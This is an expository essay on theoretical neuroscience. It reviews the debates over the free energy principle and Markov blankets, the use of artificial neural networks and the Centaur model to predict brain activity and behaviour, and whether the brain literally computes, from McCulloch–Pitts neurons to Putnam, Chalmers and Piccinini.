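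In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) did the general calculation for weakly coupled linear systems, the simplest that could satisfy the principle. They found exact Markov blankets only in special arrangements, such as a circle in which influence runs one way, or when parameters happened to cancel.

A system that is out of equilibrium keeps circulating through its usual states, much as water goes round in a stirred cup. The derivation of the principle also requires that this circulation not link the inside, the boundary and the outside. Aguilera and colleagues found that this generally holds only if the influences between them are symmetrical. Organisms rarely meet this condition. Light from a lamp, for instance, affects an eye far more than the eye affects the lamp.

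Aguilera and colleagues' most serious objection concerns averages. For each state of the boundary, the mathematics gives the average direction in which the outside is moving. Some of Friston's papers treat this as the movement of the most probable outside state, but the two differ because the average doesn't depend on how the system reached its present state. In simulations, a path calculated from the average drifted away from the true one, even with very little noise and an agent that only observed its surroundings. Friston's group has since said that the Bayesian interpretation holds only on average. Aguilera and colleagues reply that this tells us little about any individual. Organisms may on average maximise the number of genes they pass on, but that doesn't let us predict what a particular animal will do next.

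The free energy principle requires a smooth mapping between the most probable internal state and the most probable external state, so that one can stand for the other. Many linear systems have such a mapping, but they can have it without a Markov blanket.

In *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima* (2022), Ramstead and Sakthivadivel accepted that earlier papers had been ambiguous about the movement of the most probable state. They argued that Aguilera and colleagues had misinterpreted the slopes and minima of surprisal and free energy, and that the results did not undermine the principle. Conor Heins and Lancelot Da Costa also replied in 2022 and worked out when limited coupling produces a blanket. The two sides largely agree that limited coupling is not enough to guarantee one, but they disagree about how much this matters, because a principle that holds approximately could still be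 useful.

Strictly speaking, a brain does not even have the required pattern of influences. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) points out that X-rays and gravity act on neurons without first passing through the senses. These influences are usually small. The correlation in the small example, however, does not come from outside forces, and it grows as the inside and outside become more strongly coupled to the boundary.

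### Blankets around dividing spots

Linear systems are very unlike organisms. In *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?*, Pearson (2026) tested the blanket condition on a more lifelike system, a simulation of two chemicals that react and spread across a surface. One feeds the reaction, and the other, the activator, speeds up its own production. The activator gathers into spots that grow, compete for the first chemical, divide and die.

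Pearson measured the average activator level in the core of each spot and in a ring just outside it. He treated the flow of both chemicals across the spot's edge as the blanket. In about 96,000 measurements, the correlation between core and ring was −0.24. With the flow held fixed it was −0.19, so the flow accounted for about 38 percent of the variance shared by the core and ring. He also used a measure that detects nonlinear dependence and is zero only when two quantities are independent. It rose from 0.075 to 0.130 when he held the flow fixed.

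Conditioning on the flow increased the dependence between the concentrations inside and outside, because the flow depends on the difference between them. If we know the difference, learning one concentration tells us about the other. The doctor's hammer belongs to the blanket of the brain's command for the same reason, since the hammer and the command also have a joint effect. Conditioning on the concentrations at the edge instead lowered the dependence to 0.061, which is still far from zero.

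A much thicker boundary did separate a spot's inside from its outside. When Pearson held fixed the flow and a band of the surrounding chemicals about as wide as the spot's radius, the dependence between the core and what lay beyond the band fell from 0.173 to almost zero. But in the gaps between spots, where there was nothing organism-like, a thinner band was enough to separate circles of the same size from their surroundings. So a blanket of this kind does not distinguish an organism from an empty patch of the same surface.

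Pearson also calculated a variational free energy for each spot. It rose before the spot divided and fell afterwards, as one might expect if the spot were an agent resisting disorder. But it had a correlation of 0.93 with a much simpler quantity, the spot's deviation from the average spot's shape, and the chemistry calculates neither. Pearson concludes that a free energy that behaves as expected is not evidence of inference, because a flexible enough model would produce one for almost any smooth system. In 2021, Vicente Raja and colleagues had similarly argued that anyone can redescribe any system as inferring by drawing a Markov blanket after the fact, which they called the "Markov blanket trick".

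Pearson's simulation is a limited test because it contains no random noise, which Friston's construction assumes, and covers only one setting of one chemical model. He used averages of the inside and outside instead of their full states, but this is less of a problem because dependence between averages usually implies at least as much dependence between the full states. The result shows that a visible edge is not necessarily a statistical boundary, even in a system that keeps itself distinct and reproduces, but it does not show that cells or brains lack blankets.

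### What "as if" means

Even if a system meets every mathematical condition of the free energy principle, it is unclear whether the system infers anything or merely behaves in a way that we can describe as inference. Further calculation could not settle this, because both sides would accept the same equations.

In *The Physics of 'As If'*, a commentary on Kirchhoff's book *The Idealized Mind*, Friston says that "as if" means mathematical equivalence. An astronomer can treat the moon as a sphere with only a position and a velocity. Someone landing there needs to know about the craters, but Friston argues that the simple description is exact, "with no approximation", at the astronomer's scale. In the same way, he says, the activity of large populations of neurons is exactly an inference process at a suitable scale. He thinks this entitles us to interpret any brain as inferring.

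In *Response to Karl Friston*, Kirchhoff accepts the equivalence but says it holds in an idealized world, since the moon moves exactly as a sphere would only in a theoretical vacuum. He compares this to Galileo's law of equal heights, which says that a ball released from one edge of a U-shaped track should climb to the same height on the other side, whatever the shape of the track. A real ball falls short because of friction and air resistance, so the law is exact only under ideal conditions. Kirchhoff does not regard this as a criticism, since the free energy principle shares this feature with Galileo's physics.

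Kirchhoff has the stronger argument about the moon. If the Earth and the moon were rigid spheres alone in space, the average distance between them would stay the same. Lasers bounced off mirrors on the lunar surface show that the moon is moving away by about 3.8 centimetres a year, because it raises tides on the Earth. We know that leaving out the tides causes only a tiny error because astronomers can add them to the model and compare the results. Nobody has yet made this comparison for neurons. Friston adds in a footnote that deriving the Bayesian brain from the free energy principle takes three further approximations, one of them a mean-field average. Even an exact equivalence at the most general level would therefore not make a particular model of the brain exact.

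In *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022) respond to the charge of reification by arguing that their critics commit a fallacy of their own. The paper treats the scientist's model as a map and the organism as the territory. But the organism also behaves as if it had a map of its surroundings, so a good map of the organism has to include that. A scientist can describe this behavior without confusing the two maps, just as a biographer can describe a subject's opinions without confusing them with the biographer's own.

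Some proponents of the free energy principle argue that it yields the best model of a system given what the modeller knows, because it is mathematically equivalent to a standard method for making the fewest unwarranted assumptions. They compare it to calculus, which no experiment could refute, but grant that the model is only as good as the knowledge the modeller puts in. If no observation could refute the principle, we also can't use it to determine where an organism ends or what it believes without further evidence.

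Ramstead and colleagues made a more cautious case in 2025. They describe inference as "a useful explanatory fiction" and say that an object need not literally perform it. They also distinguish the scientist's generative model, which covers the organism, its boundary and its surroundings, from the guess about the surroundings that the organism's internal states only appear to encode. The literature often confuses the two. They concede that much of it says the brain contains the generative model, and that this is arguably reification.

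This defence works for the cautious version of the principle, but not for bolder uses of the Markov blanket, because a useful fiction can't show that the mind ends at the senses.

The philosopher Mel Andrews takes a related view in *The math is not the territory* (2021). Andrews separates a model's mathematical structure from its construal, the modeller's account of what the structure stands for. Andrews treats the free energy principle as only a structure, and therefore considers it a mistake to ask whether it is true or biologically realistic. Reification can occur when someone supplies a construal and forgets having done so, so the accusation of reification can apply to a particular claim about cells or minds without applying to the mathematics.

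Instrumentalism does not follow, however. In *The literalist fallacy and the free energy principle* (2022), Kirchhoff, Kiverstein and Ian Robertson criticise people who reject realism about the principle because its models do not literally match real systems. The frictionless formula is false of every block on a slope, yet gravity does pull the block down. A realist can likewise hold that a model is false in detail but captures something real about how organisms keep themselves going. The paper concludes that realism remains possible, which does not show that it is correct. To support realism, researchers would have to identify what the model gets right, as physicists can for the frictionless formula.

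In *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022) think that Bruineberg and colleagues distinguished too sharply between blankets as modelling tools and blankets as real boundaries. A modeller can begin with a blanket as a mere tool and gradually add claims about mechanisms, such as how a cell builds its own membrane. They also distinguish being a model from having one. A steam engine's governor has spinning weights that rise as the engine speeds up and close the valve that feeds it. Manuel Baltieri and colleagues showed in 2020 that the free energy mathematics fits an engine with a governor. Seth and colleagues say that the governor is a model of the engine to an observer, but does not have a model that it uses.

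They would accept that a system has a model if that hypothesis led to new predictions that came true. The recordings in which the uncertainty in a monkey's visual cortex predicted its choices are evidence of this sort, and the experimenters obtained them without defining a Markov blanket.

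## Artificial neural networks as models of seeing and thinking

The free energy principle is hard to test because anyone can redescribe almost any system in its terms. Artificial neural networks are much easier to test because they can predict how strongly a particular neuron will respond to a particular photograph, or which button a particular person will press next. These networks are programs made of many simple units, loosely modelled on neurons, with connection strengths set by training. Engineers built most of them for practical jobs such as labelling photographs. Neuroscientists then found that some predicted brain activity better than models designed to do so, and they disagree about what this success shows.

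### Comparing a network with a brain

Each unit in a typical vision network works much like the filter model of a simple cell. The units form layers, and each layer takes its input from the one before.

To compare a network with a brain, researchers show the same pictures to both. They record a neuron's firing rate for each picture and the output of every unit in one layer. Then they fit a linear map, which predicts the neuron's rate from a weighted sum of the units' outputs plus a constant. For example, a layer might have two units, whose outputs for three pictures are 1 and 0, 0 and 1, and 1 and 1, while the neuron fires 12, 5 and 15 spikes per second. The map "2 + 10 × first unit + 3 × second unit" fits all three. Three adjustable numbers can nearly always fit three pictures, so this fit proves nothing, and the researchers must test the map on a picture they did not use for fitting. If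 the units' outputs for that picture are 2 and 1, the map predicts 25 spikes per second, which the researchers compare with the recorded rate.

A neuron responds a little differently each time the same picture is shown, so researchers repeat the pictures to estimate how much of the variation in its responses any model could predict. A network's score is usually the share of this explainable variation that it predicts.

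A weakness of the method is that the map can ignore units. If one unit in a thousand behaves exactly like the neuron, the network can score perfectly whatever the other 999 do. The researcher also supplies the map's weights. A good score therefore shows that the layer contains, in a simple form, the information needed to predict the neuron, but not that any unit resembles the neuron.

### The 2014 result and what followed

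Daniel Yamins, James DiCarlo and colleagues made this method prominent in 2014. They recorded from macaques looking at 5,760 pictures of objects, such as cars, faces and fruit, on unrelated backgrounds. They also searched through thousands of network designs for ones that categorised objects well. The last layer of their best network explained just under half of the explainable variation in the inferior temporal cortex, a late visual area that monkeys need for recognising objects, which was much more than earlier models had explained. The researchers used recordings to fit the map but not to build the network, and networks that categorised better also tended to predict the neurons better. This suggested that the cortex and the network were alike because both had to solve the same problem.

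Each unit in these networks outputs a single number, so the networks have no spikes. They also lack distinct cell types and chemical signals such as dopamine, which change how real circuits behave. These omissions are abstractions, but the networks also contain false assumptions. Many apply identical weights at every position in the image, although real neurons cannot copy one another's synapses. The standard networks also learned by backpropagation, which works backwards through the layers from the error in the network's answer to calculate how to change every weight. Nobody has shown that the brain does this. These networks typically learned from more than a million labeled photographs, and infants do not learn to see that way.

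In 2021 Chengxu Zhuang, Yamins and colleagues tested the assumption about labels by training networks without them, for example by teaching a network to recognise two altered versions of one photograph as the same. They reported that these networks predicted the responses of visual neurons as well as networks trained with labels did. The study provides less evidence about backpropagation, which these networks also used.

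The link between better categorising and better prediction of neurons has not held up as networks have grown. In 2025 Abdulkadir Gokce and Martin Schrimpf reported on more than 600 networks that they had trained under controlled conditions. Larger networks and more training data kept improving the match to people's behaviour when recognising objects, but the match to neurons in the visual cortex levelled off.

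### From a good score to the same mechanism

In *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, Guest and Martin (2023) think neuroscientists often assume that if a model, such as a neural network, correlates with brain data, it does what people do. The defensible rule is the converse, that if a model does what people do, it should correlate with the data. Inferring the mechanism from the correlation is a fallacy called affirming the consequent. Their example is a pair of mantelpiece clocks that look the same and show the same time, one run by clockwork and the other by a chip. Either can be used to tell the time, but opening one doesn't show how the other works.

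They also point out that researchers treat a network's matches and failures inconsistently. Engineers can alter a photograph of a panda so slightly that people notice no change, yet a network labels it a gibbon. If a good match showed that a network works as we do, a failure like this should show that it doesn't. Researchers usually conclude instead that the network needs different training. The reflex theorists similarly attributed missing responses to inhibition.

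The logical objection is correct but doesn't make good predictions worthless, because scientists rarely claim that their evidence is a proof. Guest and Martin acknowledge this and argue that the direction of the inference matters in probabilistic reasoning too. Bayes' rule shows how. Suppose we think a network has a 20 percent chance of working as the cortex does, and a 95 percent chance of scoring well if it does. If networks that work differently score well only 5 percent of the time, a good score raises the probability that the network works as the cortex does to 83 percent. If they score well 90 percent of the time, it rises only to 21 percent. The dispute therefore depends on how easily a network that works differently can get a good score.

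The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argued in 2022 that a network can easily predict brain responses without relying on the same features as the brain. Features that occur together in the world also occur together in ordinary photographs. Cats have both the shape and the fur of a cat, so a network that relies on fur could predict the activity of a neuron that responds to shape. Bowers and colleagues therefore want experiments that vary one feature at a time, like those psychologists run, and they wrote that networks explain almost none of the findings from such experiments. Robert Geirhos and colleagues published an experiment of this kind in 2019, using pictures such as the outline of a cat filled in with elephant skin. People nearly always said "cat", while standard networks mostly classified the picture as an elephant.

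That particular difference has since shrunk. In 2023 a Google network with 22 billion weights classified 87 percent of such pictures by shape, compared with 96 percent for people. The experiments are still a stronger test than scores on photographs, because they can reveal which feature a network uses.

### Grid cells that depended on the modellers' choices

Studies of navigation show how much a network's match to the brain can depend on the way modellers set it up. A grid cell in the entorhinal cortex, a region of the mammalian brain, fires when an animal is at any point of a regular triangular lattice across the floor. In 2018 two groups, one led by Andrea Banino at DeepMind, reported that units like grid cells had appeared in networks trained to keep track of their position from their own movements, a task called path integration. The finding seemed to show what grid cells are for, since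 neither group had trained its networks to form a lattice.

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, trained more than 11,000 networks on path integration in a simulated square arena 2.2 metres wide. Most learned the task, with errors under 10 centimetres. Few developed anything like grid cells, even though a single grid-like unit was enough for a network to count and the search concentrated on settings close to those that had worked before.

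Whether grids formed depended on the output the modellers chose to represent position. Networks that gave coordinates did not form grids, and neither did networks whose output units were each most active at one spot, with activity that faded with distance. Grids appeared when each output unit had a central peak of activity and a surrounding ring where activity was pushed below its normal level. This profile favours patterns that repeat at a certain distance, so the choice of output helped to build the lattice into the network. The modellers called these output units place cells, after the cells in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is at a certain spot, but real place cells have no such ring.

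The grids also depended on other details. Three papers described the profile as the difference of two Gaussian curves, but their code used a slightly different function. When Schaeffer and colleagues used the published version with equal heights for the two curves, no grids formed. They then searched 1,086 networks with other heights and found one that matched the original results, but two networks with the same settings and different random starting points did not. The grid spacing depended on the peak width the programmer chose. A rat has several groups of grid cells, with spacing that changes by a factor of about 1.4 from one group to the next, but the networks almost always had only one group. When Schaeffer and colleagues made the output units vary in the size and number of their peaks, as real place cells do, the networks still navigated accurately but the grids disappeared.

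Ben Sorscher, Surya Ganguli and colleagues, who had produced some of the original results, replied that their mathematical theory already predicted which settings would give grids and which would not. That is a reasonable defence of the theory, but it concedes that path integration alone does not produce grid cells. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells*, questioned the theory too and concluded that grid cells in animals probably have a different origin. A review published in 2026 has the title *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*

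A 2021 paper had reported that networks with the favoured output profile predicted the activity of a mouse's entorhinal cortex, through a linear map, almost as well as recordings from other mice did. Yet these networks had few grid cells and the wrong range of spacings. Schaeffer and colleagues suggested that some networks score well because their activity varies in more independent ways, which gives the linear map more independent signals to combine. They measured this with the participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where each λ is the variance along one independent direction. Activity that varies equally in two directions and not at all in a third has a ratio of 2. Among the networks they compared, those with higher ratios had higher published prediction scores. They cautioned that this was not strong evidence, but two other groups then found the same relation for vision in macaques and hearing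 in people.

### What counts as the same mechanism

The philosopher Rosa Cao and Yamins defended networks as explanations in two papers from 2021. Kaplan and Craver had required a model's parts to correspond to parts of the mechanism. Cao and Yamins accept this requirement but point out that any such correspondence holds at some level of abstraction. Two monkeys' visual cortices can't be matched neuron by neuron. Neuroscientists still say that both monkeys see by the same mechanism, and they can predict one animal's responses from the other's with a linear map. Cao and Yamins would say the same of a network and a monkey, at that level of abstraction, if the network predicts the monkey's neurons as well as another monkey's neurons do, using the same kind of map.

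They also argue that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so two systems that both succeed at a hard task are more likely to work alike. A machine can tell whether a picture is bright or dark in many ways, but it has far fewer ways to recognise thousands of kinds of object from any angle and in any light. If showing the time is easy enough to allow many mechanisms, this would also explain why the two clocks are a misleading comparison.

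The point about monkeys is sound, because a standard that two members of the same species fail is too strict. But the entorhinal networks nearly met the proposed standard while lacking a basic feature of the tissue, so it seems too easy. Grid cells give better support to the argument about difficulty. Path integration in a small arena is a fairly easy task, and Schaeffer and colleagues themselves proposed that grids would form more reliably if networks also had to represent a very large space and correct their own errors. In 2023 Ila Fiete's lab reported that networks trained for properties of this kind developed several groups of grid cells. The evidence from vision is less favourable, since improvements in recognising objects have stopped making networks more similar to the cortex. Cao and Yamins could answer that recognising objects in photographs is still too easy compared with what a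 monkey uses its eyes for.

### Centaur

The same dispute has since moved from models of seeing to models of thinking. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) introduced Centaur, a single model intended to predict behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words. Psychologists usually build a separate model for each kind of task.

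The researchers started from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, a language model, which is a network trained to predict how a text continues. They then collected data from 160 psychology experiments, in which 60,092 people had made more than 10 million choices, and rewrote each experiment as plain text to form a collection called Psych-101. One text explains that the player must choose between two slot machines, B and C, and then lists each choice and the points it won or lost. The researchers left Llama's own weights unchanged and added new ones, 0.15 percent of the total, which they trained only to predict the choices people had made.

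Centaur's score was the average surprisal of the choices people actually made. The model was trained on data from 90 percent of the participants and tested on the rest, and also on experiments that were not in its training data. One of these experiments replaced a familiar story about spaceships with one about magic carpets, another added a third slot machine, and a third used logic problems.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
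|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| New story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Third slot machine | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logic problems | 1.65 | 1.92 | None available |

Lower scores are better. A surprisal of 0.44 is equivalent to giving each actual choice a probability of 64 percent, compared with 57 percent for 0.56. In the familiar experiments for which the researchers had a specialised model, Centaur beat that model in all but one. The uncertainty in its predictions also predicted how long people took to choose, although it was not trained on response times.

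The researchers then compared Centaur with the brain by the method that neuroscientists use for vision. Using an earlier study's brain scans of 94 people playing a game with two stages of choices, they predicted the activity in each region from Centaur's internal activity. Centaur did better than Llama, and both did much better than a conventional model of the game. Centaur's lead over the conventional model is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because a linear map can draw on far more variables in a huge network than in a model with only a few. The comparison with Llama is fairer, since the two networks are the same size. For scans of people reading sentences, Centaur's average advantage over Llama was only 0.007 in correlation.

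### Predicting choices and making them

Critics asked what information Centaur uses. Many people tend to repeat their last choice, or to alternate. For someone who repeats 80 percent of the time, a rule based only on that tendency has an average surprisal of 0.50, below the 0.56 that the specialised models averaged. Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that much of Centaur's advantage came from such patterns. When they removed the task altogether, Centaur still beat the specialised models, but when they removed the history of choices, it did worse than those models on other tasks.

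Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur on the four tasks where it had done best. They deleted the instructions in one condition, replaced them with an instruction to always answer J in another, and left only the sequence of keys that people had pressed in a third. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks when the instructions were deleted or replaced, and on two when it had only the key presses. It always did best with the original text, so it does use some of the information there.

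The test with the false instruction is hard to interpret. The people whose choices Centaur had to predict never received that instruction, so predicting well required ignoring it. But Binz and colleagues say Centaur can simulate behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words, and a person told to press J would press J. The result for the keys alone also shows that the specialised models were fairly easy to beat. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) note one reason in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*. Psychologists usually fit such models to each participant separately, and Binz and colleagues' procedure did not allow this.

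Namazova and colleagues also distinguished predicting the next choice from generating a whole series of choices. A rule that repeats the last choice predicts a real player quite well, because it sees each switch after the player has made it. Left to play by itself, it takes no notice of the rewards. They ran Centaur by itself on three tasks:

- In the first, one of two slot machines paid out 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent, and after 50 rounds the two swapped. Centaur adapted only weakly, and in some runs it never switched. Llama without the extra training behaved more like the simple learning model that the researchers used as their standard in place of human players.
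- In the second, people explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one. Centaur predicted their choices about as well as a specialised model, but did not show this effect in its own play.
- The third was a card-sorting test outside its training data, in which the sorting rule changes without warning. Centaur made many more errors than people do, and a specialised model beat it at both predicting and generating.

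Binz and colleagues had run this kind of test themselves and called it much stronger than predicting one choice at a time. On the second task, they reported that Centaur scored about as well as people, averaging 54.1 points to their 52.8, and explored the less familiar machine to a similar degree. A model can match people's average score without matching their pattern of choices, which may explain part of the disagreement, but the two findings about exploration are harder to reconcile.

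Namazova and colleagues argue that Centaur does not yet meet the standard for a useful simulator of people, a standard that an instrumentalist would also apply. They do not object that it lacks a mechanism. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is extremely useful even though it does not model how they fold.

### Does Centaur explain anything?

Bowers and colleagues object that Centaur would not explain human thought even if it simulated it perfectly. In *Centaur: A model without a theory* they argue that predicting behaviour well does not explain it, and that Centaur lacks the most basic limits of the human mind. According to *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025), a news article republished by Kritik Bakis, they found that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people commonly manage about seven. They could also prompt it to respond in one millisecond.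 Digit memory was one of the Psych-101 tasks on which Centaur had clearly beaten the specialised model. It had learned to predict people's answers in that task without acquiring the limit the task measures.

*Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues more broadly that Centaur is on the way to a unified model of behaviour without cognition. The same method could fit any statistically regular data, from people or anything else, so its success does not depend on facts about minds. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) questions whether Centaur is general at all, arguing that every experiment gives it the same task, continuing a text. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) says that Centaur's makers assume functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does, without defending it.

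Binz and colleagues had already run a test relevant to the charge that Centaur could fit anything. In simple economic games, Centaur predicted players' moves correctly 64 percent of the time when the players were human and 35 percent of the time when they were artificial. People also predict human players better than artificial ones. Binz told The New York Times (2025) that Centaur had therefore picked up things that are important for human cognition. The result supports the conclusion that the trained model is specific to people, even though the method that produced it is not, but it does not show that Centaur and people reach their predictions in the same way. The researchers had not answered Live Science's questions about Liu and Ding's results by the time its article appeared.

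The *Nature* paper is more cautious than the name "foundation model of human cognition" suggests, and describes turning Centaur into a unified theory as the next step. It shows how Centaur could help with an experiment in which people chose between two products after seeing which of four experts, who differed in reliability, approved of each. DeepSeek-R1, a language model, was given the data and proposed that people were choosing the product with more approvals and using the best expert to break ties. The researchers turned this into a formal model, which fitted the data better than three existing theories but much worse than Centaur. The new model's Akaike information criterion, a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters and is lower for better models, was 181.7, compared with 72.5 for Centaur.

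The researchers then looked at the choices that only Centaur had predicted. In all of these, people had picked the product with fewer approvals because a more reliable expert liked it. So the researchers replaced the strict rule with a weighted mixture of the two strategies. The new model scored 71.7, as good as Centaur, and its workings are easy to understand. The researchers had used Centaur to estimate how predictable people's choices are, which showed them where their own theory was wrong. Centaur doesn't need to resemble a mind for this use, and if either model explains people's choices, it is the small one.

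Milena Rmus, one of Centaur's makers, has also worked with colleagues on producing such models without Centaur. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes their 2025 system, GeCCo, in which a language model writes cognitive models as short, readable programs. These programs predicted people's choices at least as well as Centaur and the best handmade models did.

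## Whether the brain literally computes

The artificial networks of the last section descend from a 1943 paper, *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, by the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts. They wanted to show that a net of neurons could carry out logic, not to predict how any particular neuron fires. Their result encouraged many scientists to say that the brain is a computer. Whether that is literally true depends on what it takes for a physical thing to compute, which philosophers still dispute.

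### Neurons as logic gates

McCulloch and Pitts made five assumptions about neurons:

- A neuron either fires or stays silent, with nothing in between.
- It fires if a fixed number of its excitatory synapses are active at about the same time, whatever it did earlier.
- The only delay that matters is the time a signal takes to cross a synapse, so the whole net moves in equal steps.
- A single active inhibitory synapse stops the neuron from firing.
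- The connections never change.

The assumption about all-or-nothing firing is close to the truth, because a given neuron's spikes are all about the same size. The other assumptions are idealizations. A neuron that has just fired is harder to excite, most inhibition only makes firing less likely, neurons share no clock, and learning changes synapses. The model also abstracts from the cell's chemistry.

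Under these assumptions, a neuron works as a logic gate. A neuron with two excitatory inputs and a threshold of 2 is an AND gate, because it fires one step later only if both inputs fired. With a threshold of 1 it is an OR gate, because it fires if at least one did.

| A | B | Active inputs | Threshold 2 (AND) | Threshold 1 (OR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
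| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

If B is inhibitory and the threshold is 1, the unit fires for "A and not B". A second unit can fire for "B and not A", and a third, with a threshold of 1, can fire if either of them does. Together they compute "A or B, but not both" two steps after the inputs arrive.

McCulloch and Pitts proved that this works in general. For any net without loops, a logical statement about which inputs fired at which earlier steps describes exactly when each unit will fire. They could also build a net for any such statement, as long as it did not require a unit to fire when nothing had fired before. Nets with loops can do more, because activity can circulate indefinitely and preserve a trace of an old event. They added that a net with an endless tape to write on could compute whatever a Turing machine can. A Turing machine is an imaginary device, described by Alan Turing in 1936, that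 reads and writes symbols on such a tape by fixed rules. In the 1950s the logician Stephen Kleene showed that without the tape, nets with loops can do exactly what a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of possible states, can do.

McCulloch and Pitts also checked two of their own idealizations. They showed that a net with all-powerful inhibition can do anything that a net in which inhibition merely raises the threshold can do, though it may take a different number of steps. They also argued that for any net that learns, there is a larger net with fixed connections that behaves the same way. They warned that this formal equivalence was not a factual explanation of learning, which they thought depended on continuous electrical and chemical changes.

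McCulloch and Pitts's theorem is about what nets of idealized neurons can do, and it provides no evidence that the brain consists of such nets. Yet they declared that the fundamental relations of psychology are those of two-valued logic, which is a claim about people. Two years later, the mathematician John von Neumann used these idealized neurons as a notation to describe the design of an electronic computer. Part of the later resemblance between computers and brains therefore came from engineers borrowing a simplified description of neurons.

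### Modelling a system and saying that it computes

Scientists can use a computer to study something without believing that it is a computer. Astrophysicists simulate galaxies, but as Maley points out, none of them says that a galaxy computes anything. Engineers likewise simulate heat flow inside a laptop to stop it from overheating, although the heat flow is not one of the laptop's computations.

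Neuroscientists simulate the brain on computers and also describe the brain itself as computing, and they do not always keep the two separate. A computer solves the Hodgkin–Huxley equations step by step, while the axon they model simply changes its voltage. But neuroscientists who say that the fruit fly's compass adds up the fly's turns to work out its heading mean that the circuit itself does the adding. A successful simulation is not evidence that a circuit computes, since nearly anything can be simulated.

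To claim that a circuit computes, we need an account of implementation, the relation between a physical system and the computation it carries out. On the standard account, a system implements a computation if some mapping f from its physical states to computational states preserves the transitions between them. If the physical state p turns into p′ and f(p) = A, then f(p′) must be A′, the state that follows A in the computation.

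An electronic gate with two inputs might treat anything above 2 volts as high and anything below 0.8 volts as low, and give a high output only if both inputs are high. An engineer who uses high for 1 and low for 0 has an AND gate, but one who uses high for 0 and low for 1 has an OR gate, because the output is then 0 only if both inputs are 0.

| Inputs | Output | High is 1 | High is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
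| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

Engineers choose a matching between a computer's physical states and its computational states, then build the machine to fit it. Nobody chose a matching for the brain, so anyone who says the brain computes has to explain which matchings count.

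### Could a rock compute anything?

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in *Representation and Reality* (1988) that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, if any matching of physical states to the automaton's states counts. Suppose an automaton goes on, off, on, off. A rock warming in the sun passes through four slightly different physical states, r₁, r₂, r₃ and r₄, in successive minutes. If "on" means "r₁ or r₃" and "off" means "r₂ or r₄", the rock also goes on, off, on, off, and the laws of physics take it from each state to the next. The same method works for any other sequence.

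John Searle, another American philosopher, similarly argued in the early 1990s that the wall behind him contained so many moving molecules that some pattern among them matched the steps of a word-processing program. He concluded that computation is not a physical feature of things, because it depends on someone interpreting them. If he and Putnam were right, "the brain computes" would be true but uninformative about the brain.

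The philosopher David Chalmers replied that implementation depends on causal structure, and that Putnam's matching covers only what the rock happened to do. To implement a computation, a system must also be able to take the right steps from other states and with other inputs. The electronic gate meets this condition for all four combinations of inputs, including those it has never received. Putnam's definitions don't specify what the rock would have done if it had started "off". Chalmers also required that when a computational state has several parts, each part should correspond to a separate part of the physical system. A net of 100 McCulloch–Pitts units has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, or about 10³⁰, and a matching has to give the right next state for every one. The rock's four minutes cover almost none of these transitions.

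His answer defeats the claim that everything computes everything, but the gate can still be described as computing either AND or OR, since each description fits all four input combinations.

Gualtiero Piccinini, a philosopher of computation, adds the requirement that a computing system be a mechanism with a particular function. On his account, as Ma and Kanai (2026) summarise it in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, that function is to manipulate certain physical states according to a rule that depends only on differences between the states, not on what they are made of. The same computation could therefore use voltages or gears. A rock doesn't compute because it has no function. A stomach has a function and follows regularities, but it doesn't compute because digestion depends on particular chemicals.

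On Piccinini's account, the labels 0 and 1 are arbitrary, so "AND" and "OR" are equally good names for the gate's rule. But 3 volts and 5 volts count as the same input because the gate responds to them in the same way, not because we group them together. The gate therefore sorts voltages into two kinds and combines them by a fixed rule whether or not anyone observes it.

Applying this account to neurons does not require McCulloch and Pitts's picture. In 2013 Piccinini and the physicist Sonya Bahar argued that nervous systems compute, but in a way that is neither digital nor analog. Spikes are separate events, unlike the smoothly varying quantities in an analog computer, but the features that usually matter, their rate and timing, vary continuously.

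### The case against literal computation

Chirimuuta thinks the computational picture of the brain is a case of Whitehead's misplaced concreteness. In her view, brains are so varied and changeable that neuroscientists have to simplify them, both in their equations and in their laboratories. She sees a computational description as one of these simplifications, as the reflex arc was, so its usefulness does not justify treating it as what the brain really is. According to Haueis in *Book Symposium on The Brain Abstracted*, she challenges people who read the models literally to show how a brain could implement a computational description in a nontrivial way, and that a living brain and a machine can really carry out the same computation.

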